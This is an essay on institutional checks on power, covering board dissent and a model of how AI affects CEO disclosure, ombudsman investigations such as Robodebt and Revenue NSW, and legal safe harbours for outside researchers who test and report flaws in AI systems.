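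Overall, dissent seems to damage a director's position at the company where she dissents, and it helps her elsewhere only if other companies want directors with a reputation for independence. A company can't create that demand, but it can reduce the immediate harm to her. Only the shareholders who elected a director should be able to remove her, and her fee should not depend on the chair's approval.

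Legal liability gives directors another reason to speak up. In Italy, a director who was not negligent escapes liability for a harmful decision if she promptly has her dissent recorded in the minutes and informs the head of the company's statutory auditors. Resigning alone does not protect her. In China, dissent reduced the chance that regulators would punish a director of a sanctioned company from about 44 to 31 per cent. But heavier penalties can also drive directors away from the companies that most need someone to stay and object. Yang's *The Economics of Independent Director Exit and Voice* found that independent directors resigned more often after China raised the fines for failing to detect false accounts, especially from the companies where false accounts were most likely.

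### When the chief executive can ask an AI instead

Directors can object only to problems they know about, and they often learn of them from the CEO. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025, revised August 2026) is a theoretical paper on how AI changes what a CEO tells her board. In the paper's model, the board advises the CEO but can also dismiss her, so she has a reason to hide any problem she cannot solve.

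In the model, the CEO finds a problem, such as whether to buy another company. She works out an answer and checks whether it is right. Her ability and the problem's difficulty vary at random, and without AI she succeeds half the time. When she fails, she can stay silent or ask the board. The board will probably find the right answer, which would earn her a bonus, but it will also learn that she failed. A tough board then replaces her, but a friendly one keeps her. The owners decide in advance how likely the board is to be tough, and the model uses this probability as its measure of the board's independence.

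Suppose the board solves 80 per cent of the problems that the CEO brings to it, and her bonus is worth 0.8 times as much to her as keeping her job. Asking for help gives her an 80 per cent chance of the bonus, which is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the job. She will ask as long as the risk of dismissal is no higher than 64 per cent. If the owners chose a tougher board than that, she would keep quiet and the board would learn less. With AI available, the highest risk she will accept is

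(board's success rate − AI's success rate) × bonus ÷ value of the job.

If she then gets an AI that solves 60 per cent of the problems she cannot, but does not improve her own skills, she still solves 50 out of 100 problems and the AI could solve another 30. The share that needs the board therefore falls from 50 to 20 per cent.

She cannot tell which 20 those are, because in the model she has no time to check the AI's answers. For each of the 50 problems she has to choose between a private answer that is right 60 per cent of the time and a board that is right 80 per cent of the time but may dismiss her. At the old bonus of 0.8 times the value of the job, she would accept a dismissal risk of only 0.2 × 0.8, or 16 per cent. If the owners still want her to ask, they need a friendlier board. That would make her job safer, so they can also cut her bonus, in this case to 0.5 times the value of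 the job. With less to gain from a right answer, she will accept a risk of only 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 per cent.

Once the owners have made these changes, the CEO takes all 50 problems to the board, as she did before. The AI does harm even though she doesn't use it, because its availability forced the owners to make the board less independent. A CEO who cannot solve her problem now has a 10 per cent chance of dismissal, down from 64 per cent. The company keeps more weak CEOs, and the CEO is no better off, since lower pay cancels out the greater security.

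If the AI also improves the CEO's own skills, profits can rise because she solves more problems herself. But the owners still choose a less independent board, and the higher profits would make that easy to overlook.

### How far to trust the model

This is a theory, and no company data yet show that boards have become friendlier because of AI. The model also assumes that the board remains a better adviser than the AI, which is less likely to hold as AI improves. If the AI became the better adviser, the CEO would have no reason to consult the board, even a friendlier one.

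The CEO in the model always knows when she has failed, but a real one may not. Ferreira and Li cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro in which people who could see an AI's answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered many more questions, got them right less often and became more confident. A CEO who reacted the same way would not go to the board because she would not realise she needed help.

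The main limitation of Ferreira and Li's model for dissenters is that it treats the board as one person and sets aside conflicts among its members, so it cannot show what happens to a minority-elected director on a divided board. Her position may well be worse, because a real CEO could seek advice from the friendly directors and leave out the one who might object. The owners would then not have to change the board at all. A CEO who can get most of her advice from an AI needs fewer friendly directors. Marchetti and colleagues also worry that insiders who fear public dissent may settle matters in one-to-one meetings, which weakens the board as a place for open discussion.

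### When the board gets its own AI

Directors can use AI too. If it makes them better advisers, the CEO gains more by asking them, and the owners can choose a tougher board. But Ferreira and Li find that if AI helps both sides equally, the board ends up less independent than before. Suppose AI raises the board's success rate from 60 to 80 per cent, while the share of her hard problems that the CEO's AI can solve rises from zero to 20 per cent. The board's advantage stays at 60 points, but the CEO's bonus falls by a sixth, and so does the risk of dismissal she will accept. The board would become tougher only if AI helped it considerably more than it helped the CEO.

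AI might also help directors discover a problem that the CEO has not mentioned. This makes no difference in the model, because the owners have already chosen a board friendly enough that the CEO reports everything. At a company where the CEO does hide problems, a separate source of information could be very valuable.

Ferreira and Li add that the CEO would share more if her contract penalised withholding information and the board could prove she had done it. They exclude this from the model because strategic problems are too complex to describe in a contract beforehand. A company could still write a narrower rule requiring executives to use a company system for any AI analysis behind a board proposal, with a record kept for directors to read.

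A CEO could get around the rule by using her own phone. She might also ask less candid questions if she knew directors would read them. So it would be better to give directors the analysis that supports or contradicts the final proposal, rather than every early draft. If they later discovered that she had hidden an unfavourable analysis, they would have a clear breach to act on.

### Give directors information that management has not selected

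Management can also control a board by deciding what it knows, which is sometimes called epistemic capture. Directors who can vote freely may still approve nearly everything, because nothing they read gives them a reason to refuse. Managers have always been able to write selective reports, but AI makes this easier to do by accident, since an AI-written summary can leave out an awkward fact that no manager decided to hide.

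At the lender whose software counts part-time wages as zero, a summary for the board might accurately report the reversal rate and how few applicants appealed. A director who read it could ask for better reviewers or a simpler appeal form, but she would not know to ask about part-time wages unless she saw the reasons for the reversals.

Directors' outside contacts can fill some of these gaps. *Network centrality and dissent voting by directors on boards* finds that Chinese directors dissent more if they are central to the network of people who sit on several boards. The study links this to better information and more concern for their reputations. But the effect is weaker for independent directors, and contacts at other companies are unlikely to know how a lender's software treats part-time wages.

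The company should therefore give each director, and not only the board as a whole, these rights:

- to read the documents behind any summary, including the reasons for successful appeals
- to question the staff who run the AI system without their manager present
- to hire an adviser or use a different AI system, from a budget that the majority cannot cut

If only the board as a whole held these rights, a majority could vote not to use them. Staff also need protection from retaliation to answer honestly. Confidentiality is a fair concern, particularly if a minority-elected director has ties to a competitor, but the company can bind her to secrecy and exclude her from matters where she has a conflict. The chair alone should not decide what counts as a conflict.

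Any second AI system should work from the original records, as an appeal reviewer's system should, and directors should choose the questions themselves. Asking "Which refused groups would have repaid most often?" is more likely to expose a problem with the cut-off than asking "Is the model performing well?"

### Why an AI should not hold the dissenter's seat

The law often prevents a company from making an AI a director, even though an AI can read every document and has no personal ties to the other directors. Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person. A company could still invite an AI to advise the board or let a human director follow the AI's recommendations.

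Research on human directors finds that they dissent more when they no longer depend on the person who appointed them and when they have a reputation to protect. An AI system has no career or personal liability, and whoever manages its contract can change its instructions or replace it after an inconvenient answer, so there is reason to be wary of relying on it to dissent. A minority-elected director who chooses and controls her own AI gets its help with the documents and still has a legal duty to act on what she learns.

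### People who do not own shares

None of these directors represents Ruth. A director elected by minority shareholders owes her duties to the company and all its shareholders, and she may support a cut-off that turns away good borrowers if it raises profits. Employees, customers and benefits claimants need their own representatives, whose powers do not come from shareholders.

Germany gives employees two kinds of representation. In companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers' representatives generally hold half the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees management. They can still be outvoted, because the chair has a second vote to break ties, and the shareholders' side can choose the chair if the board cannot agree on one. Employees also elect works councils at their workplaces, which cover fewer subjects but have more power over some of them.

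Under Germany's Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the works council's agreement before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. If the two cannot agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. This is an effective check because the council can delay a new system against the employer's wishes and may get the terms of its use changed. An employee who objects to AI that scores her calls can raise this through the council before the system is introduced, rather than having to appeal after a bad score.

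The Act also addresses the council's lack of technical knowledge by letting it bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense where it needs one. Since 2021, the law has treated an expert as necessary whenever the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, so the employer can no longer argue that the council should manage without help. The two sides must still agree on the expert and the fee, which can cause delay. An organisation copying the rule could set a fee scale and let the council choose from an independent list.

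A works council can negotiate over software that scores call-centre staff, but it has no general right to negotiate over how the same company scores its customers. A lender could set up a similar body for borrowers, with members chosen by debt-advice charities, the right to an expert, and the power to delay a change in the cut-off score for loans until an outside panel had ruled on it. Shareholders would object that outsiders should not set the price of risk. Allowing the body only to delay changes and refer them to the panel would answer much of that objection.

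Some AI companies have tried to protect the wider public by changing who elects the board. In 2023, Anthropic announced its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees would have no financial stake in the company and would gradually gain the power to elect a majority of its directors. This is a much stronger check than one reserved seat, because those directors could outvote the rest.

The 2023 design also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic explained this as a safeguard for an experimental arrangement, and it is reasonable to want a way to remove trustees who act badly. But the trust may need to overrule those same shareholders, and enough of them acting together can take away its power to do so. Anyone judging such a body should read the company's current charter to see who can amend it. A safer rule would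 require the trustees' consent or, failing that, public notice and enough time for them to challenge the change before it takes effect.

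## Give an ombudsman the powers an AI system demands

A benefits claimant has no seat on a board, and she may not know enough about the system that decided her case to appeal. An ombudsman can investigate her case for free and look for the same fault in other people's cases. Since most ombudsmen cannot order a remedy, their value as a check depends on what they can find out and what happens when an agency rejects their recommendations.

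### Public ombudsmen and ombudsmen inside organisations

Sweden created the first parliamentary ombudsman in its 1809 constitution. Today a parliament or government appoints most public ombudsmen for a fixed term, and the agencies they investigate cannot dismiss them. They can normally demand documents and question officials, and many can open an investigation without receiving a complaint.

Legislators rarely let ombudsmen give orders, because that would make them more like judges. Agencies would reasonably ask for lawyers, formal hearings and a right of appeal. An ombudsman who only recommends can work faster and can criticise a decision that is lawful but unfair, although the agency may reject the recommendation.

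Some companies, universities and hospitals have their own ombudsman. Senior management usually appoints the ombudsman, and staff or customers can raise problems in confidence. Under the International Ombudsman Association's standards, these ombudsmen should stay neutral and informal and leave formal investigations to others. An employee of the lender whose software counts part-time wages as zero might report the problem to such an ombudsman before she dared tell her manager. But the ombudsman could not demand to see the software, and the chief executive might be able to end his contract. To make him an effective check, the lender would have to give him a fixed term, access to its records, the right to publish, and a direct line to directors whom the chief executive did not choose.

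### How Robodebt calculated debts

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt ran from 2015 to 2019 and demanded repayment of welfare benefits. It used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The Department of Human Services took a person's yearly pay from tax records and averaged it over the year's 26 fortnights. It then compared that average with the income she had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the department demanded money back unless she could show that she had not under-reported.

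Suppose a student earned nothing while she was on benefits from July to December, then earned $26,000 from January to June. The system assigned $1,000 to every fortnight of the year, including the 13 for which she had truthfully reported no income. She then had to prove that she had earned nothing in those fortnights, even though she had no payslips for them. The scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so she might have had to do this years later.

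The law required the department to use what people actually earned each fortnight. In 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. The proposal that a Cabinet committee approved in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The government went on to wrongly take more than $750 million from 381,000 people, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

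### What officials hid and what the Ombudsman left out

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who oversees Australia's federal agencies, opened an own-initiative investigation on 10 January 2017 after receiving many complaints. The office used its statutory powers to request documents, including legal advice. The Department of Human Services withheld some of them, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023).

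The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, later found that officials from the Department of Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff on 16 January and did not mention the 2014 advice. After the investigation began, the department obtained a second advice, which the Royal Commission found to be wrong and influenced by pressure on the lawyer who wrote it. When the Ombudsman asked for the department's legal advice in February, the department pasted text from both into a new document and explained away the contradictions. It also said that the 2014 advice concerned a different version of the scheme, which was false, and it withheld the original instructions to the lawyers too, which would have shown this. In *Inquiry into Oversight Legislation Amendment Bill 2024*, the current Ombudsman, Anderson (2024), quotes the Royal Commission as calling the combined text "as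 dishonest a document as the Commission has seen".

The Ombudsman's staff were still not convinced by the advice, and a draft of their report discussed whether the scheme was legal. The final report, published in April 2017, omitted that discussion. Richard Glenn, then acting Ombudsman, told the Royal Commission that he chose not to comment on legality because he could not reach a clear conclusion. The Royal Commission found at least seven reasons for doubt. It thought Glenn should have seriously considered getting advice from the government's central legal practice, or at least formally recommended that the department get outside advice. Failing that, he could have kept the draft text.

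According to the Royal Commission, the investigation "did more harm than good" because the report gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy" and its defenders an answer to critics. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission still summarised the 2017 report as determining that the scheme met legislative requirements, although Glenn says he avoided that question.

The department had paused the scheme to fix problems and resumed it after the report. It kept using averaging until late 2019, when the government's Solicitor-General advised that aspects of it broke the law. That November, the government agreed to court orders in a case brought by a woman named Amato. The orders, reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2021), declared that averaged tax data could not establish that she owed a debt. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond ‘quiet criticism’* (2023) points out that a court has to wait for a real dispute,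 whereas an ombudsman can act before one arises. In this case the Ombudsman began work almost three years before the orders but did not stop the scheme.

In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a former deputy secretary of the Department of Social Services, had engaged in serious corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. The Department of Human Services had assured her in 2015 that it would not use averaging, and she later discovered that it had. She told the Ombudsman neither fact and supported the other department's claim that the scheme was lawful. The commission also found that a second official had misled Wilson's department in 2015, and it cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because criminal courts cannot hear key admissions witnesses made during its investigation. Both officials had retired by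 then, so the findings may do little to deter others.

Dishonest officials were only partly to blame for the failure. The Royal Commission, quoted in the Parliament of Australia's *Introduction and key issues*, also criticised deficiencies in the Ombudsman's own processes. Honest answers from officials would have made his task much easier, but his staff already knew enough to publish their doubts.

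### A Dutch warning that came early enough

The Dutch National Ombudsman was much more outspoken during the childcare-benefits affair. The tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered many to repay tens of thousands of euros. It used a risk model to help select applications for checking. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax authority had discriminated by using applicants' nationality for this purpose.

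In August 2017 the Ombudsman, Reinier van Zutphen, published *Geen powerplay maar fair play* ("no power play but fair play"), a report on 232 families whose benefit the authority had stopped because it suspected their childminding agency of fraud. He found the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. The government did not accept that recommendation until an advisory committee repeated it in November 2019. In January 2021 the government resigned over the affair.

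Van Zutphen's finding was correct and public, but the government could ignore it with few immediate consequences. His inquiry was also about particular families, and reading their files could hardly have shown how the risk model treated Dutch and foreign applicants in general.

### An ombudsman who got his own legal opinion

A case from New South Wales, Australia, is more encouraging. The state's debt-collection agency, Revenue NSW, can order a bank to pay overdue fines from a customer's account without asking a court or warning the customer. Complaints about these orders rose from 38 in 2011–12 to 220 in 2014–15 as the agency issued more of them. In January 2016, it fully automated the process. Some people discovered at the supermarket till that their accounts were empty. They did not complain about automation because they "didn't even know about it", the state's ombudsman, Paul Miller,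 said in Information Age's *NSW bank raiding AI was unlawful*.

The NSW Ombudsman's *Revenue NSW* (2024) reports that a first investigation led the agency to leave a minimum sum in each account and to consider hardship. In December 2018 the Ombudsman also suggested that the agency get outside legal advice on whether it could automate the orders at all. Revenue NSW decided that it didn't need any, because it had added an official to approve each day's batch.

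The Ombudsman therefore hired senior counsel, who advised in October 2020 that the original system was unlawful and that adding an official had not fully solved the problem. iTnews' *Revenue NSW unlawfully collected debts using automated system* explains that no authorised person had gone through the reasoning the law required before issuing an order. The Ombudsman published the opinion in 2021. Revenue NSW changed the system that year and again in 2022, after taking its own legal advice.

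The Ombudsman's counsel still considered the system unlawful in 2023, but the state's Solicitor General disagreed, and the Ombudsman accepted that Revenue NSW could reasonably rely on the Solicitor General's view. His final report found that the original system had been contrary to law until March 2019 and that the next version had been defective until 2022. According to the NSW Government, Revenue NSW committed to all his recommendations. The Ombudsman achieved this without the power to give orders, but it took more than five years after his office first suggested getting legal advice. It also did not settle the legal disagreement, which only a court could do.

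### Powers to find out, publish and delay

An ombudsman first needs access to records without agencies filtering them. Since 15 February 2025, Australian officials have been legally required to use their best endeavours to help the Commonwealth Ombudsman, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Enhanced oversight of the APS*. Investigators can also search an agency's computer systems themselves, on its premises or remotely.

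The government expected agencies to partition their systems so that investigators would see only relevant data. Anderson objected that his office, not the agency, must decide what is relevant. In 2017 the Department of Human Services had withheld material after deciding for itself what the investigators wanted. Anderson is right, although an agency should be able to ask a judge to protect sensitive records unrelated to the case.

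An ombudsman must also be able to test the system, because some faults, such as the gender differences in the LSE study, do not show up in any one person's file. Investigators should be able to run altered and invented cases through a copy of the version that made the decisions, so that the tests affect nobody. The agency's contract with its supplier should guarantee this. Investigators will need technical staff to design the tests and interpret the results. A small office could share specialists with other ombudsmen or hire a university team, but it should not depend on the agency's supplier.

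The Ombudsman needed independent legal advice, not testing, to settle whether Robodebt was lawful, and he already had the power to obtain it. When investigators have serious doubts that the agency cannot answer, the law should therefore require the ombudsman either to get an outside opinion or to publish the doubts. One sentence in the 2017 report saying that the legality of averaging was unresolved would have made the report much harder to use as a defence.

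The ombudsman should also be able to put a question of law to a court or tribunal before anyone sues. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the Ombudsman's powers to refer matters, or to recommend referral, should extend to Australia's new review tribunal. A power only to recommend referral is weak because an agency that fears the answer can refuse. A ruling within six months of the April 2017 report would have come about two years before the orders in Amato's case.

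The agency should have to stop collecting the disputed money while the court considers the question. This pause would make the ombudsman an effective check in the strict sense. An overcautious ombudsman could hold up a sound programme, so a judge should be able to lift the pause quickly. The risk is modest for debts, since an agency that turns out to be right can still collect them later.

Finally, the ombudsman must be able to publish over the agency's objection. Officials deserve a chance to correct mistakes first, but should not be able to delay publication indefinitely. The NSW Ombudsman showed his draft to the agency and offered it to the minister. He then published all the legal opinions, including the one that disagreed with his own counsel, which let readers judge the dispute for themselves.

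### How often institutions accept an ombudsman's proposals

The European Ombudsman investigates the EU's institutions. For cases closed in 2024, those institutions responded positively to 72 per cent of the office's proposals, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). They accepted 89 per cent of proposed solutions to individual cases and 78 per cent of suggestions for improvement.

The total also includes formal recommendations. The report gives no separate rate for these, but it must be below 72 per cent, because the overall figure is lower than the other two. These recommendations usually follow a finding of maladministration that the institution has not put right, so they probably include the hardest disputes. In one such case, the Ombudsman recommended that the European Commission review its slow procedures for authorising dangerous chemicals, and the Commission's reply did not address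 this.

A public body that deploys AI may likewise readily correct one claimant's record but resist withdrawing a system it has spent years building. If it accepts a recommendation, somebody has to check whether it follows through. If it rejects one, it should have to publish its reasons by a fixed date and defend them before a parliamentary committee. Under such a rule, Dutch ministers would have had to explain in 2017 why they would not compensate the 232 families.

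### Look for systems before anyone complains

The people whose accounts Revenue NSW emptied could not complain about a system they had never heard of. The NSW Ombudsman's *A map of automated decision-making in the NSW Public Sector* (2024) tried to find such systems without waiting for complaints. University researchers invited state departments, agencies and local councils to list the automated tools they used or planned to use within three years. The definition of these tools included those that only support a human decision, because agencies sometimes assume a process isn't automated if a person is involved.

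The researchers received details of 213 tools. Some large departments had not replied and some answers were plainly incomplete, so the Ombudsman sent every department the list and said that he intended to publish it. They all responded, and the total rose to 275. He used no legal powers, but the prospect of appearing in an incomplete public list seems to have helped.

The list still has large gaps. Cyber Daily reports that only about a quarter of 439 public bodies took part and that a search of websites, procurement records and other public sources found another 702 possible tools. Some of those may be duplicates or may not involve automated decisions. A few officials told the Ombudsman privately that disclosure might attract unwanted scrutiny. The Ombudsman concluded that voluntary reporting will not produce a complete register.

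The survey gave investigators an idea of where to look, although it did not establish whether any of the tools were lawful or accurate. Lawyers had helped design fewer than half the tools reported to the researchers. Robodebt's designers had also failed to involve their department's lawyers properly. An ombudsman with a compulsory register could start with tools that take money or stop benefits, giving priority to those that no lawyer has examined.

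This work needs its own staff, because complaints can take up all of an office's time. The European Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries in 2025, of which 480 came from complaints and only 12 were own-initiative or strategic.

### More complaints, and how many of them AI explains

The European Ombudsman handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54 per cent from 2,264 in 2024. The office attributes this partly to AI tools that suggest it to people looking for help. Some of that advice is wrong. Complaints outside the office's remit rose by 62 per cent and accounted for 860 of the 1,226 extra complaints. The office opened only 19 per cent more inquiries.

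This pattern fits chatbots sending people to the wrong office, but it could have other causes. The complaints outside the office's remit also included mass complaints about the Middle East, European defence and Romania's annulled presidential election. Complaints within the remit rose by 42 per cent, so the office also heard from several hundred more people it might be able to help.

In the United Kingdom, the Parliamentary and Health Service Ombudsman (PHSO) investigates government departments and the health service in England. PHSO's *Demand across the public service ombudsman landscape* (2025) compares six offices.

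| Ombudsman | Cases, 2024–25 | Rise since 2022–23 | What the office counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parliamentary and Health Service | 9,692 | 25% | Complaints accepted for primary investigation |
| Local Government and Social Care | 12,611 | 25% | Assessment decisions |
| Housing | 7,082 | 42% | Final decisions |
| Scotland | 3,065 | 39% | Complaints taken to preliminary investigation |
| Wales | 3,232 | 16% | Complaints received |
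| Northern Ireland | 1,333 | 27% | Complaints received |

The figures for housing and local government count decisions, which can rise simply because an office works faster. Only the figures for Wales and Northern Ireland count complaints received, and they rose far less over two years than the European figure did in one.

PHSO lists AI as one of three causes, along with strained public services and greater awareness of ombudsmen, and says that nobody yet understands the causes well enough. For *Generative complaints*, Rosenbaum obtained monthly figures from a dozen British complaints bodies and found a broad rise. He thinks AI very likely contributed but calls the evidence circumstantial. He also cites an American study that found signs of AI-written text in 18 per cent of complaints to the US consumer finance regulator. Many of those people might have complained anyway and used a chatbot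 only for the wording, so AI did not necessarily cause 18 per cent of the complaints.

Offices could use complaint forms to ask people how they found out about the office and whether they would have complained without AI, then compare how often they uphold complaints from each group. At present, the British offices' high uphold rates, between 71 and 86 per cent where PHSO gives them, provide little evidence about AI, because weak complaints may never get far enough to be included.

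### What extra complaints do to waiting times

Suppose an office receives 200 complaints a month, closes 200, and has 200 waiting. A new complainant waits about a month. If intake rises by 25 per cent to 250, the queue grows by 50 a month, reaching 800 after a year and 1,400 after two. Because the office still closes 200 cases a month, the wait grows to four months and then seven. It would stay at seven months even if intake then fell back to 200. If the office could then close 220 cases a month, it would need about five years to bring the wait back to one month.

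Handling misdirected complaints quickly shortens the wait. Suppose 35 of the 50 extra complaints each month fall outside the office's remit, about the same share as in the European increase, and each of these takes a tenth of the usual work. The wait after a year would then be about two months instead of four.

In October 2025 the European Ombudsman stopped registering emailed complaints and began replying with a link to its online form, which guides people through the requirements. The share of complaints outside its remit fell from about 67 per cent in the first ten months of the year to 47 per cent in the last two. Part of that fall may be only because the office no longer counts emails as complaints, and some people with good cases may give up when asked to fill in a form. The office should check how many people who email go on to complete the form, and offer help by telephone.

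Delay matters most to people who are already losing money. PHSO's average wait for an assessment was 67 days, long enough for someone to make several payments on a debt she doesn't owe. Ombudsman offices should take such cases first and look for a common cause when many similar complaints arrive together.

### The ombudsman's own use of AI

Ombudsmen are turning to AI to cope with the extra work. The European Ombudsman lets staff use it to improve drafts, research the law, and summarise or analyse large documents. Its rules forbid using AI to decide cases, make recommendations, judge whether a complaint is admissible, or set priorities. Staff must check the output and remain responsible for it.

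The summaries carry the same risk of omissions as those in asylum cases. The office's independence is also in question because its general-purpose AI tool belongs to the European Commission, the subject of about 60 per cent of the inquiries the Ombudsman opened in 2025. An agreement bars Commission staff from reading the Ombudsman's material without permission, but the Commission still runs the tool and could change or withdraw it. An ombudsman investigating an AI system should not rely on a tool that the investigated body controls.

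PHSO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) ethics and transparency policy* (2026) requires the office to log all prompts and outputs and to tell complainants when it has used AI. Human caseworkers must decide every complaint that gets past triage, the initial sorting. But the policy leaves open automated decisions during triage, with a right to human review afterwards. If PHSO automated those decisions, a claimant refused by one program could have her complaint rejected by another, and she would have to object again to reach a person.

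It would be safer to let software suggest how to sort complaints but require a person to read each one before rejecting it. At five minutes each, reading the 2,249 complaints outside the European Ombudsman's remit in 2025 would have taken about 190 hours, or roughly a tenth of a full-time working year.

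## Grant the right to test the system and report faults

An ombudsman who can compel tests has time to examine only a few systems a year. Other people could find many of the faults he misses, if the organisation running the system can't stop them. At the lender whose software counts part-time wages as zero, a staff analyst, a university researcher or a debt-advice charity could expose the fault by scoring two invented applicants with the same income, one from full-time work and the other from part-time. None of them could make the lender repair it. A right to test therefore has to come with protection for the people who use it and a duty on the organisation to respond.

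### Who picks the questions and who can bury the answers

| Who tests | Who usually picks the questions | Who sees the findings first | Who can suppress them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team | The manager who commissions the work | The same manager | Management, by editing the report or keeping it from the board |
| Outside researchers | The researchers, unless the company selects the projects | The company, often weeks before publication | The company, by ending access or threatening to sue |
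| Affected groups or their representatives | The group | The group | Nobody easily, although the organisation can refuse access beforehand |

An internal red team, assigned to challenge a plan, can examine a system most closely. It can use real records, question the engineers and test the system before anyone relies on it. But its members depend on management for their budget and their careers. The lender could reduce that dependence by letting the team choose some of its own questions and by sending its unedited findings to every director on the day the chief executive gets them. Managers could attach a reply but not change the findings.

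Outside researchers may depend on the company for access even though their jobs don't depend on it. A company that picks its testers can choose not to invite those who embarrassed it last time.

Affected groups often have the best reasons to test for a particular fault. A charity that sees a dozen part-time workers refused loans in one month will think to test how the system treats part-time wages, while a researcher might not. But the charity may have nobody who can design the test, and the lender can dismiss its findings as biased. Working with a university would help with both problems, as long as the charity still chooses what to test, because academics may prefer questions that are easier to publish.

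### What stopped outside researchers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, March 2024) described how companies discouraged outsiders from testing generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators. The companies' terms of service prohibited tests for most sensitive flaws. These terms were meant to deter criminals, but they also applied to researchers, and a company could enforce them by closing an account or suing.

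*A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist, without warning or explanation, after his tests found a "visual plagiarism problem" in its image generator. Of the seven companies examined, only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney showed any sign of an appeals process for such penalties. The paper calls this an implicit threat to ban people who demonstrate safety flaws. A researcher who needs her account for other work has good reason to study something less sensitive.

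Some companies ran programmes that gave selected researchers access. Applicants with contacts inside the company seemed to do better, and others might never hear back. Much of this evidence comes from the researchers' experience and informal talks with colleagues. They acknowledge that it leaves out everyone the rules had deterred, so it can't show how much research the rules prevented.

### Two safe harbours

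Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbour, under which a company would not sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its published rules for reporting flaws. The company would treat their work as authorised under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American anti-hacking law. It would also not bring claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software.

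A technical safe harbour would protect the researcher's account. The company would not restrict research because the results might hurt its interests, and it would restore any account it had wrongly suspended. Researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep the details confidential for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and stop testing if they came across other people's data.

At the time, Meta and Anthropic reserved the right to decide, at their "sole discretion", whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This let them withdraw protection from anyone whose findings they disliked. The proposal would let a researcher defend her conduct in court instead.

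Courts are too slow to help a researcher who loses her account halfway through a study, but there are two other ways to protect her access. A university or non-profit could vet researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse, which the company could trace through the researchers' access keys. Or the company could hear appeals after a suspension, ideally with outside reviewers. Vetting gives researchers more certainty, but it becomes another selective programme if the company accepts only two or three partner institutions. A company could reasonably offer both.

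These promises cannot stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and some tests of image generators could produce material that is illegal whatever the tester's motives. But the proposal had some effect. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to academic research on model safety after reading a draft.

A safe harbour, which is a promise not to sue researchers, helps much less with testing a lender's scoring model than with testing a chatbot that anyone can open an account with. People outside the lender can't run a thousand invented applicants through its model, so the lender would also have to provide a test copy.

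### What has changed since 2024

In October 2024, the US Copyright Office refused to exempt "trustworthiness" research on AI from section 1201, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy explains that the Office also decided that several common research methods, including opening a new account after a suspension, don't break section 1201, which makes the refusal less of a defeat for researchers. An official quoted in Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* said the Office was not passing judgment on the proposed research.

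Gaps remain, especially for studies of whether a system discriminates. Existing protections mostly cover security research, and these studies may not qualify. Bypassing encryption for such a study could still violate section 1201, and the anti-hacking law is a separate risk. The Copyright Office considers exemptions only every three years. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions for the current round closed on 24 August 2026, so anyone who missed that date will have to wait for the next round.

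The Justice Department said in 2022 that it would not charge good-faith security researchers under the anti-hacking law. HackerOne (2025), which runs schemes that pay outsiders for finding flaws, told the White House's science office that nobody had yet extended such protection to wider research on AI's trustworthiness. HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor in January 2026. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* reports that companies adopting it promise not to take legal action, and to support researchers if a third party makes a claim over authorised research.

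HackerOne's commercial interest in more testing doesn't make the scheme a bad one. The larger problem is that the scheme is voluntary, so the companies with the most to hide can stay out. The leading AI companies have also kept tighter control of their own programmes. OpenAI selects its outside testers and chooses which of them get each project, and some may work as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic tells researchers not to disclose a vulnerability without notice from the company, though it says it supports their right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing.

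Researchers have tried to improve what happens after someone reports a flaw. In 2025 a group led by Longpre found that people who discovered a flaw either emailed the developer and heard nothing or posted it on social media. Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025) describes the group's proposal for a standard report, safe harbours, and a Disclosure Coordination Center that would pass reports on and track developers' responses. The center makes sense because a flaw in one model often appears in others trained on similar data. Likewise, if ten lenders rented the same scoring software, a flaw found at one would often appear at the others.

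The group has since built part of this. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) first surveyed 12 existing reporting systems. Only three let people report anonymously, and the survey found little evidence that AI developers publish reports or share them with competitors. One form had seven fields and another had 53. The group's own form requires six answers and can send a report to many developers and incident databases at once. Security researchers tried early versions on real flaws and helped improve the form. Nobody has yet shown that it leads to more reports or faster repairs.

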